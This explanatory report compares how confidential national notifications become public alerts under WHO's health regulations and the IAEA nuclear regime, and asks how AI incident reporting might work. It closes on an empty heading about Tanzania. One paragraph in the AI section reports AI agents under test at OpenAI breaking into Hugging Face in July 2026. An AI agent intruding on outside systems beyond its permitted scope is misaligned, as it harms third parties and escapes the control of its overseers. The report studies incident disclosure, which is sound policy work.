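# How confidential national reports become public international alerts: disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and AI incidents

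## What separates a confidential notification from a public alert?

When something dangerous happens in one country, other countries usually learn of it from that country's government. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which took their present form in 2005, oblige states to report outbreaks and other health events that may cross borders to the World Health Organization (WHO). The Early Notification Convention, adopted in 1986 within months of the Chernobyl accident, obliges a state to report a nuclear accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to any country that the radiation may reach. Reporting requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. California and the European Union now require AI companies to report certain serious incidents to an authority, but those reports do not necessarily reach other countries or the public.

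A notification is an official report of an event from a government to an international body or to another government. A public alert is a warning that an international body publishes for everyone. The two can contain the same facts, but they differ in who may read them and who made that decision. After a health ministry notifies WHO of an event, the public may hear of it days later or not at all.

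### The chain from first sign to public alert

Between the event and the alert lie five links:

1. Someone detects the event, for instance a doctor, a reactor operator or an engineer reading computer logs.
2. A national authority learns of it.
3. An international body learns of it.
4. Other governments learn of it.
5. The public learns of it.

Public health has the clearest deadlines. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes a target called 7-1-7, which a growing number of countries use: detect an outbreak within seven days, tell the public health authorities within one, and start the response within another seven. The national government then has 24 hours to tell WHO, according to the study's protocol, *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Those 24 hours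 start only when the government has determined that the event may matter internationally, which can take a good deal of time.

Reports often stall well below the national government. Talwar and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, who are trained to investigate outbreaks, in 19 countries and territories. Half said lack of staff was a high-impact barrier to reporting, so a lot of non-reporting is due to a lack of capacity. But 22 said the same about pressure not to report, and 24 about fear of punishment or blame. One interviewee described a provincial office that would not pass a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, to the central level because the head of the provincial hospital would have been in trouble. Another had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town that did not want to declare it. Sometimes a doctor got a blocked report through because they knew somebody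 at the ministry. The study is good evidence of how reports are blocked, but the sample is too small and self-selected to reliably show how often this happens.

The national government holds the report before it reaches WHO. One interviewee described confirming the outbreak and responding to it first, then writing to WHO a week or two later. Since WHO's *International Health Regulations* were revised after the 2003 SARS epidemic, WHO can act without waiting for that letter by using unofficial sources, meaning any source other than the responsible government's own notification, such as news reports, doctors, laboratories or other states. It can then ask the government to confirm, correct or deny the information, a step called verification. The *International Health Regulations* require states to verify such information.

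Once an international body receives a report, it decides who else sees it, within any confidentiality rules its members have set. WHO circulates information to governments. The IAEA does so through USIE, a website open only to official contact points. Onward sharing is when the authority that received a confidential report passes it to someone else. Each round makes the report harder to keep secret, because every new government that reads it can also publish or leak it.

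So far, the legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents cover only companies' reports to authorities. California gives frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026, *Deviant Machines*).

### What WHO and the IAEA are, and what they cannot do

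WHO, founded in 1948, is the United Nations agency that directs and coordinates international health work. It has 193 member states, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, not counting the United States, which announced in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that it had finished leaving. WHO runs a global early warning service, and its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, which was the highest formal alarm for most of the Regulations' history. WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or order a government to report, and failing to report carries no penalty (One Health Trust, 2011). In Health Policy Watch's *WHO's Legal Mandate Is Weak In Responding To COVID-19 Emergency*, the international lawyer Gian Luca Burci called the system for making states comply "very weak", and a WHO legal officer replied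 that only the member states could give the organisation more power. WHO also cut almost 3,000 posts, 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to KFF.

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, writes safety standards and inspects nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. Its inspectors' legal powers concern nuclear material, so it has no general right to enter a damaged power plant, and its safety standards do not generally bind states. In an emergency, it receives reports, checks them with the country concerned and passes them on, but it cannot force a government to send one. Outside emergencies, it runs separate systems for learning from events at power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers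 these systems as one possible pattern for AI.

### Why those who know may stay silent

Neither body can compel a government to report, so whether it does depends largely on whether it wants to. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model the choice as a game in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. Reporting may bring medical help and will probably bring trade sanctions. Suppressing the evidence may avoid the sanctions but makes a wide epidemic more likely. The government bears the sanctions alone, while the harm from an epidemic is shared with other countries. A government that counts only its own losses will therefore sometimes stay silent when a report would make the world as a whole much better off.

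The losses after a public alert can be large. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Some of that loss came from fear of the disease itself, which keeping the outbreak confidential would not have prevented for long. After the West African Ebola epidemic, tourism fell across the whole of Africa, including in countries with no cases.

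There is some evidence that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines which of 54 African countries reported meningitis to WHO. In 1988, after an outbreak during the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination of pilgrims, which made it inconvenient for a country to report meningitis. From 1996 an international scheme supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic. Between 1988 and 1996 the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After 1996 it rose by about six. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change significantly in either period. The fall in meningitis reporting was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", among countries that could credibly deny an outbreak.

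The vaccine half of this result is stronger. When the researchers compared meningitis directly with measles, the fall after 1988 shrank and became only marginally significant, while the later rise remained. But WHO standardised meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the rise. The study is also observational, so it cannot prove that the incentives caused the changes.

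Companies have their own reasons to keep incidents confidential. A written finding about what went wrong can become evidence of negligence in court, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to signs in cyber insurance that firms suppress forensic findings for that reason. Companies also worry about embarrassment and competitors. Their most respectable motive is security, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. That is a decent argument for delaying the public alert, but a much weaker one for keeping the flaw from other governments whose hospitals or banks run the same software.

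*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that WHO's access to unofficial sources also weakens the motive to hide an outbreak. A government that expects WHO to find out anyway gains only a delay by hiding it.

### Why confidentiality can bring in more reports

Aviation gives the best reason to doubt that every report should be public from the start. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. Christensen, who worked for the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, banned the authority from disclosing the reports, and barred prosecution of anyone on the basis of their own report. Flight safety reports rose by more than 75% over the next two years, according to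 *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The authority still published yearly summaries for the public, without names.

Denmark changed three things at once in 2001, so the rise does not show what confidentiality did by itself. The earlier fall is easier to interpret. Fear of punishment can have an effect of the same size. Moxon, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, says that reports from Dutch air traffic controllers dropped by 50% after prosecutors brought a case against three of them. Confidentiality does not always work, however. Wei and Heim point out that only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined a confidential scheme based on the aviation model. They also found little research on whether confidentiality matters when the law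 already requires a company to report. Most of the encouraging evidence is about pilots and controllers, who fear for their jobs, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that companies and governments behave similarly.

In an invented example, ten countries use the same AI systems, and companies in one of them see 100 incidents a year, each worth knowing about in all ten. If that country's authority publishes every report, companies file 20. If it keeps every report to itself, they file 60. If it hides the companies' names and sends half of the reports abroad, they file 50. One warning means one country learning of one incident.

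| What the authority does | Reports filed | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 20 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Keeps everything to itself | 60 | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| Hides names, sends half abroad | 50 | (25 × 10) + (25 × 1) = 275 |

Total secrecy triples the number of reports but produces the fewest warnings. Hiding the names produces the most, but only if the authority sends enough reports abroad. If it sends fewer than a third, publishing everything produces more. The result also depends on a guess about how much publicity deters companies from reporting. If they filed 40 public reports instead of 20, publishing would produce 400 warnings, and the authority would have to send 78% of its confidential reports abroad to match that. Reporting duties for frontier AI are too new to show how many reports companies would file publicly or what share of confidential reports an authority would send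 abroad.

### AI incidents, near misses and who sees them first

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard". This category includes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions. Wei and Heim instead count near misses as incidents.

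The disagreement matters because near misses probably offer most of the lessons. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a reporting rule that covers only incidents that cause harm would exclude most of the warnings.

The company that runs an AI system is usually in the best position to notice a near miss, because the evidence is in its logs and there may be no victim to complain. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who studied 18 incidents from 2026, write that the operator "controls the record, the labels, and the timing". Outsiders sometimes disclose an incident first. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI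 linked the intrusion to its agents four days later. But a team inside OpenAI had seen worrying behaviour as early as late May, and nobody outside the company was in a position to ask about it.

An outbreak fills clinics, and radiation from a damaged reactor can set off detectors in other countries, as it did after Chernobyl, so a government cannot easily keep either one secret. An AI incident may leave no trace abroad, or a trace that nobody there can interpret without the company's records. Who, if anyone, can move an AI report from confidential notification to public alert if the company or government that holds it objects?

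## When may WHO act on unofficial reports and make an outbreak public?

WHO may use an unofficial report of an outbreak, such as one from a newspaper or a doctor, without the government's permission, as long as it asks the government about the report first. Its Director-General may also declare an international emergency even if the affected country disagrees. WHO has much less freedom with information a government gives it in confidence. It may share that information with other governments only in certain circumstances, and with the public in even fewer. Most of these rules date from 2005, when WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations after SARS.

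### What SARS exposed

WHO's members adopted the forerunner of the Regulations in 1951 and gave it its present name in 1969. By 1981 governments had to notify WHO of only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. They had no duty to report a new disease. If a newspaper reported an outbreak and the government did not, WHO had no power under the Regulations to act on the report.

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a previously unknown virus, appeared in Guangdong in southern China in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease in the province. WHO asked the government about it, and the next day the health ministry reported about 300 cases and five deaths. Ten days later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the infection to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.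 WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. By the time the epidemic ended in July, SARS had infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774.

WHO had followed up an informal report although it had hardly any legal authority to do so. In May 2003 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked the Director-General to keep taking such reports into account and to alert other countries where necessary, after informing the government concerned. In 2005 the Assembly wrote this into new Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. Under the new Regulations, countries must report any event, whatever its cause, that might become an international emergency, not only the three diseases listed in the old ones.

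### Surveillance, notification and consultation

The Assembly amended the Regulations again in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) prints the whole text with each change marked.

Article 5 requires every country to build the capacity to detect and report dangerous events. It also requires WHO to gather its own information. In an average month, WHO's public health intelligence unit scans 60,000 pieces of information, finds about 1,000 relevant signals and identifies about 35 new events, according to Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*.

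Article 6 requires a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and then to keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of the measures it has taken. Annex 1 gives the national authorities 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so a government that meets both limits will notify WHO at most three days after the report reaches those authorities. No comparable limit in hours applies to the clinic or provincial office that may have held the report before then.

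When an event is too unclear to assess, a government should keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do, under Article 8. Before 2024 the wording was "may" instead of "should". WHO gives consultations the same confidentiality as notifications, so a nervous health ministry has a fairly safe way to raise a problem early.

### How a government decides whether to notify

Officials make the assessment with a flowchart in Annex 2. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events that might matter internationally, they work through four questions:

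1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

An event is notifiable if the answer to any two of the annex's four main questions is yes. The annex divides these into eleven narrower questions, and a yes to any one of those is enough for a yes to the main question above it, which makes the threshold quite low. One of the narrower questions under the fourth heading is whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information, so press attention can help create a duty to notify.

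On 2 May 2026 the United Kingdom notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the Atlantic. Two people had died and a third was critically ill. WHO (2026) later identified the cause as Andes virus, a hantavirus that people usually catch from rodents in South America. None of the diseases named in Annex 2 fits this cluster, but the 2024 amendments had added clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause to the events that countries must assess using the annex's questions.

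The impact was serious, with two deaths among one ship's passengers, whose average age was 65. The event was also unusual, since hantavirus infections mostly occur in rural places and seldom pass between people. The first two answers are therefore already yes. The risk of spread was clear too, because the ship carried passengers from 23 countries, according to WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026), and one of the dead had flown from Saint Helena to Johannesburg while ill. The fourth answer is probably yes as well, because the annex counts events in places of intense international tourism, though WHO advised against any travel or trade restrictions.

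The first passenger died on 11 April, and nobody tested him for an infection. A laboratory confirmed hantavirus in another passenger on 2 May, the same day WHO was notified. WHO published a notice for the public two days later, on 4 May. The notification came 21 days after the first death. The 24-hour limit did not shorten that delay, because nobody had yet identified the disease.

### What WHO may do with an unofficial report

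Article 9 allows WHO to use unofficial sources. WHO first assesses a report from these sources by ordinary epidemiological standards. Before acting on it, WHO must consult the government of the country concerned and try to obtain verification.

Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to answer or at least acknowledge the request, and to supply whatever public health information is available. According to Hamblion, 66% of responses in 2022 arrived within 24 to 48 hours. That is respectable for a system without penalties, but a third of the responses took longer.

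The Regulations require WHO only to "attempt" to get an answer from a government before acting, so a government cannot stop WHO by ignoring its request. But they do not specify when an attempt has failed. A government that acknowledges the request at once and then sends scraps of information for a week has arguably met the first deadline, and WHO must judge for itself when to stop waiting.

WHO must also offer to help assess the danger, which can include sending experts. Under Article 10, if the government declines, WHO should share the information it has with other governments when the risk is large enough to justify this. WHO must take the reluctant government's views into account and keep encouraging it to accept help. Before 2024, the article used "may" instead of "should". "Should" is stronger, but it doesn't oblige WHO to share the information, as "shall" would. The article covers sharing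 only with other governments, not with the public.

People who supply unofficial reports have limited protection. Under Article 9, WHO makes the information available to governments and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor who fears punishment for bypassing the ministry would presumably qualify, but cannot be sure that WHO will agree.

### When confidential information may travel further

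Article 11 governs what WHO does with the information it holds. The general rule favours sharing: WHO must send governments, in confidence and as soon as possible, whatever they need to respond to a public health risk. An exception protects three kinds of information, namely notifications under Article 6, consultations under Article 8, and reports from one country about a danger it has found in another, which fall under the second paragraph of Article 9. WHO may use these to verify and assess the event and to help the country. Without the agreement of the state concerned, it may not make them generally available to other governments until at least one of the following is true:

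- The Director-General has determined that the event is a PHEIC.
- WHO has confirmed evidence that the infection or contamination has spread internationally.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to stop international spread, or that the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for international control measures immediately.

WHO must consult the country about its intention to share. It does not need the country's consent once a condition holds.

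The conditions for publishing are stricter. WHO may publish protected information only if it has already made it available to governments, other information about the same event is already public, and people need an authoritative and independent account. Article 11 therefore allows WHO to use protected information to confirm or correct public reports of an event, but not to be the first to disclose it.

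Ordinary unofficial reports fall under the first paragraph of Article 9, which the exception does not list. The four conditions therefore do not apply to what WHO learns from a newspaper, a doctor or a laboratory. WHO must still seek verification and consult the country before sharing, and it still sends the information to governments in confidence. But it does not have to wait for proof of international spread or for a PHEIC.

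It is less clear whether WHO may also publish such a report. The conditions for publication apply only to protected information, and no clause permits or forbids publishing the rest. It seems more natural to read the words "in confidence" in Article 11 as a rule about how WHO writes to governments than as a ban on repeating what newspapers have already reported. A cautious government could still argue that the words cover everything WHO sends out under that article.

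In a hypothetical example, a health ministry notifies WHO on Monday of twelve cases of an unknown fever, includes laboratory results, and asks WHO to keep the information confidential. On Tuesday a local newspaper reports nine of the cases. After asking the ministry about the story, WHO can tell other governments about those nine. It must keep the other three cases and the laboratory results confidential until one of the four conditions holds or the ministry agrees to share them. If the ministry had not notified WHO on Monday, WHO would have less information but could share all of it.

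This gives governments a decent reason to notify early, since confidentiality protects what they report themselves but does little for information that someone else reveals. It also means that if a neighbouring country tells WHO it has found an imported case, that report is protected, but a newspaper article about the same patient is not. This inconsistency probably matters little in practice, because an imported case is evidence of international spread, and the restriction no longer applies once WHO has confirmed it.

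| How WHO learned of the event | Telling other governments | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own notification or consultation | With its agreement, or once one of the four conditions holds | After telling governments, if the event is already public and people need an authoritative account |
| Another country's report of an exported or imported danger | Same as above | Same as above |
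| News media, doctors, laboratories | After seeking verification, if governments need the information to respond | No express rule |
| Any source, followed by a PHEIC | The Director-General must tell all of them | The Director-General must then tell the public |

The last row describes the only provision that expressly allows WHO to be the first to tell the public about an event that a government reported in confidence and wants to keep secret.

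### The restricted website and the public notice

WHO uses separate channels to inform governments and everyone else. The Event Information Site is a secure website for the National IHR Focal Points, the national offices that WHO can contact at any hour. Each posting describes the event, the response and WHO's assessment of the risk. Hamblion notes that before posting, WHO sends the text to the relevant focal point to check its accuracy.

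WHO's public channel is Disease Outbreak News, which it has published for more than 25 years. Its notices contain much the same information in more general terms. Between 10 and 50 people in WHO's headquarters, regional offices and country offices help produce and clear each notice, which must slow publication. WHO also writes rapid risk assessments, which it does not publish in full but may share with governments.

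In an average month, some 35 new events lead to about ten postings on the restricted site and five public notices. Governments therefore routinely learn of events that the public does not hear about from WHO. Many of the events without a public notice presumably turn out to be minor, so these figures do not show that WHO is concealing 30 outbreaks a month.

For the cruise ship, WHO used both the restricted site and public notices. On the restricted site, it gave focal points its risk assessment, forms for investigating cases, guidance on getting passengers off the ship and the technical details that laboratories needed to test for the virus. The public notices contained the case histories, a summary of the risk and advice. WHO used the restricted site mostly to get working documents to the right offices rather than to keep them secret.

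### Who declares an emergency

The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Between 2007 and 2022, WHO received reports of 4,861 events and declared seven PHEICs, or about one for every 700 events.

The Director-General decides whether an event is an emergency, but Article 12 requires him to consult the country where it is occurring first. If he and the country agree that it is an emergency, he asks a group of outside experts, the Emergency Committee, what measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also considers whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General then makes the final decision.

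So the affected country has no veto, but it can influence the outcome in several ways. The Director-General has to consider the information the country provides, and the country is often the main source. Under Article 48, the committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected country. Article 49 entitles the country to present its views to the committee, though it may not ask for a postponement to do so.

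The committee has no veto either. In July 2022 the Director-General declared mpox an emergency although the committee had failed to reach a consensus. In May 2026, after consulting the governments of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, he declared an emergency over Ebola in the two countries before the committee had met (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Three days later he said that this had never happened before and that the committee had since met and agreed with him (WHO, 2026).

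The text leaves some room for argument about that step. Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" when determining an emergency, and it is hard for him to consider that advice before the committee exists. But the same article says that when he and the country agree on the determination, he asks for the committee's views on recommendations. The 2026 announcement relied on that paragraph, which he could not have used if the country had objected.

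### What a declaration obliges countries to do

Once the Director-General has declared an emergency, he must issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or isolating patients. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless he extends them. He issued a first set after the Ebola declaration, which accompanied WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee met again in August, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that he kept the emergency in force.

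A declaration therefore cannot force a country to close its borders or keep them open. In May 2026 WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade because of the outbreak, saying that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings. A country may still do so if it complies with Article 43. Its measures must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours, unless a recommendation already covers the measure. WHO may then ask the country to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

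Most of countries' binding duties apply before any declaration. They must detect outbreaks and notify WHO, answer requests for verification, and keep sending information. A declaration affects secrecy mainly by changing what WHO can and must disclose. It lifts the restriction on sharing the country's confidential reports with other governments, and it requires the Director-General to tell the public about the determination and his recommendations, with the evidence behind them.

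Governments dislike WHO declarations, even though these are not binding, partly because other countries can still respond with the travel bans and trade restrictions that the recommendations advise against.

### What changed in 2024

COVID-19 persuaded many governments that the Regulations needed revising. WHO's *Proposed Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022) contains the American submission that started the negotiations. The submission proposed changes to thirteen articles, including those on notification, verification and deciding whether an event is an emergency. In 2022 the World Health Assembly could agree only to shorten the time before future amendments take effect from 24 months to 12. It adopted a wider package by consensus on 1 June 2024, in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024).

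The best-known change is the "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. It is a PHEIC that a communicable disease causes and that meets four further tests:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of causing it.
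- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General uses the same procedure to decide on this level. None of the tests has a numerical threshold, so he has wide discretion. The Assembly asked him to develop a risk assessment method to guide such decisions. He found that the 2026 Ebola epidemic did not qualify.

The new level adds nothing to WHO's power to disclose, because a pandemic emergency is always also a PHEIC, and a PHEIC already lifts the restriction. A proposed "early action alert", for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still call for WHO's advice, might have mattered more for disclosure, but governments rejected it. Other changes set up a committee of states to support implementation, with no power to punish, and require each country to name a national authority to coordinate its work under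 the Regulations. The four conditions in Article 11 stayed almost word for word the same. The most useful change affecting when secrecy ends was probably the firmer wording on consultation and on uncooperative governments.

### Whom the amendments bind

Under WHO's Regulations, unlike under most treaties, an amendment binds every party that does not reject it in time. The 2024 amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

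By then eleven of the roughly 200 parties had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of these said their constitutions or laws required further approval at home, and most of the seven promised to withdraw the rejection once they had it. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 changes, so their timetable was later. They had until March 2026 to object, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2026 for any of them that did not.

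A country that rejects an amendment remains under the earlier text. The 24-hour limits, the right to use unofficial reports and the Director-General's power to declare a PHEIC all date from 2005, so they still apply whether or not a country accepts the amendment.

### The United States

In June 2024 the US government welcomed the amendments it had helped to start, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* recounts. In July 2025, under a new president, it rejected them two days before the deadline. When CDC announced the withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, it cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, failure to reform and lack of independence from member states' political influence. The United States had by then stopped funding WHO and withdrawn all its personnel.

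WHO disputes that the US withdrawal is complete. Its constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on condition that the country paid its dues. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $278 million, and the State Department said it would pay nothing before leaving. The official register of parties to WHO's constitution still listed the United States afterwards, according to Just Security. According to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, the World Health Assembly was preparing in May 2026 to suspend the country's voting rights over the debt, which would treat the United States as still a member.

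Leaving WHO and leaving the Regulations are separate matters. If WHO is right and the United States is still a member, it remains under the Regulations as they stood before the 2024 amendments. If the withdrawal is valid, its position is less certain. Countries outside WHO can be parties to the Regulations, and Article 64 lets them leave with six months' notice. That suggests quitting WHO does not by itself end a country's obligations, although the article seems to be meant for countries that joined the Regulations from outside WHO. Either way, there is a good argument that the United States must still notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it, and must still answer when WHO asks about one.

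## How has the health system performed when governments were silent or slow?

WHO often learns of outbreaks from someone other than the government concerned, and it has twice publicly reported a suspected outbreak in Tanzania that the government denied. Governments answer most of its questions, though many miss the 24-hour deadline. People discover outbreaks sooner than they did before the 2005 Regulations took effect, but it is much less clear that the public hears of them sooner. In the West African Ebola epidemic and in COVID-19, WHO had the legal power to declare an emergency earlier than it did.

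### Who tells WHO first

WHO keeps an internal database of the events it assesses. WHO (2022) counted 5,013 events from 2001 to 2020 that turned out to be real. It listed WHO as the first source for 66% of them and national governments for 34%.

The 66% figure overstates how much unofficial sources contribute. It includes reports from WHO's own country offices, which in Africa pass on what health ministries tell them. It also covers several years before 2007, when governments did not yet have national focal points to send reports. Between 2007 and 2020, governments were the first source for an average of 43% of events a year.

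The regional figures are more useful. In 2020 governments were the first source for 82% of events in Europe and 74% in the Americas, so unofficial sources probably accounted for up to about a quarter of events in either region. Over the two decades, the governments' share was lower in both regions, between 50% and 60%. In Africa it was only 19% in 2020, but WHO suspects that the low African figures reflect changes in how its staff record events, so this database can't show how often African governments are the last to report.

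Finding those events requires screening many articles. Between July 2023 and March 2024, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, screened about 1.64 million. PAHO (2024) reports that this produced 1,590 possible signals, of which 22 needed verification by a government, or about one for every 75,000 articles.

### How fast governments answer

The best figures on verification come from two regions. Two reports by WHO (2020) give the share of replies that arrived within 24 hours, one for 2018 and the other for 2019, and the 2022 report gives the share for 2020.

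| Replies within 24 hours | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 39% | 43% | 62% |
| Europe | 67% | 88% | 88% |

These percentages are based on few requests. In 2020 WHO sent requests about 42 events in the Americas. Governments answered 26 within a day, eight within two days and four later than that, and never answered the other four. In Europe WHO sent only 17 requests, and two of the replies took more than 48 hours. WHO thinks the pandemic made governments answer faster that year, so the 2020 figures may overstate how quickly they usually answer. WHO had too little data to calculate a figure for Africa.

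The share of events WHO labels "unverifiable" is a rough measure of complete government silence. WHO uses the label when, despite its best efforts, the government supplies nothing that would confirm or refute the event. Of the 7,321 events in the database, 341 (about 5%) ended that way. That share is fairly low, but it may leave out some cases of concealment, because a government determined to hide an outbreak might send a false denial, and WHO might then close the file as "no outbreak".

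More recent figures are harder to find. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reports that delays in notification and verification continued in 2023 but does not say how long they were or which countries caused them. In May 2026 Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked the World Health Assembly for more information on requests that governments had not answered within 24 hours. This seems reasonable, since publishing late replies by country would cost WHO little money, though WHO might lose some goodwill.

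### Whether outbreaks come to light sooner

The main before-and-after study is *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016). It searched three informal reporting systems for 347 outbreaks taken from WHO's public notices. One of the systems was ProMED, through which experts check and circulate outbreak reports. For each outbreak, the study estimated when the first patient fell ill, when somebody discovered the outbreak and when the public first heard of it.

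Outbreaks took a median of 20 days to discover, 32 days to become public and 49 days to appear in a WHO notice. The median time to become public was 43 days in Africa, compared with 19 in the Western Pacific.

After the revised Regulations took effect in June 2007, discovery became faster, with a hazard ratio of 1.84. This means that on any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered than before. If that daily chance stayed constant during an outbreak, the typical delay would fall by about 46%, not by the 84% that Kluberg and colleagues describe. For the time until the public heard, the ratio was 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.49, which is compatible with either a decent improvement in public communication or none.

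It is doubtful that the Regulations caused even the faster discovery. When Kluberg and colleagues split the data at other years, the improvement was largest around June 2005, two years before the new rules applied. Governments may have started preparing early, SARS had frightened them, and internet use was growing everywhere. The study has no comparison group to separate these causes. Its sample also consists of outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so it excludes any that governments successfully concealed, which seriously limits what it can show about whether the Regulations reduce secrecy.

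The longest delays became rarer. Before the change, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year took more than 102 days to discover, but afterwards none in the sample did. Outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* compared outbreaks by who first told the public. Outbreaks that non-governmental sources reported first became public about ten days earlier on average than those governments reported first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Governments became about 6% faster at reporting outbreaks each year between 1996 and 2009, a statistically significant trend. Competition from unofficial sources may have pushed governments to report sooner, though the study cannot show that.

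In October 2026, WHO announced a strategy under which, by 2030, every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO, 2026). That target is extremely ambitious, given that the median in the older data was 20 days.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The first patient in the West African Ebola epidemic was probably a small boy in southern Guinea, who fell ill in December 2013. Local doctors did not recognise the disease, and nobody tested for Ebola until March. After a French laboratory confirmed the virus, Guinea notified WHO by the ordinary route under Article 6, and WHO published a notice on 23 March 2014. The three-month delay was mostly due to the failure to diagnose the disease.

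WHO declared the Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after its first notice. Liberia had confirmed cases by the end of March and Sierra Leone in May. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating many of the patients, warned that the epidemic was out of control. When WHO made the declaration, there were almost 1,800 known or suspected cases. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026).

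WHO was slow to use its power to declare an emergency. The Director-General could have called an Emergency Committee at any time after the virus crossed the first border, but she did not do so until August. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency in early June. They worried that the affected countries would see a declaration as hostile and that it would hurt their economies. An outside expert panel that reviewed WHO's response called the delay unjustifiable.

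An earlier declaration would probably have brought money and staff sooner, though it is hard to estimate how many lives that would have saved. It would not have revealed a secret, because everyone who followed the news already knew about the outbreak.

### Suspected Ebola in Tanzania, 2019

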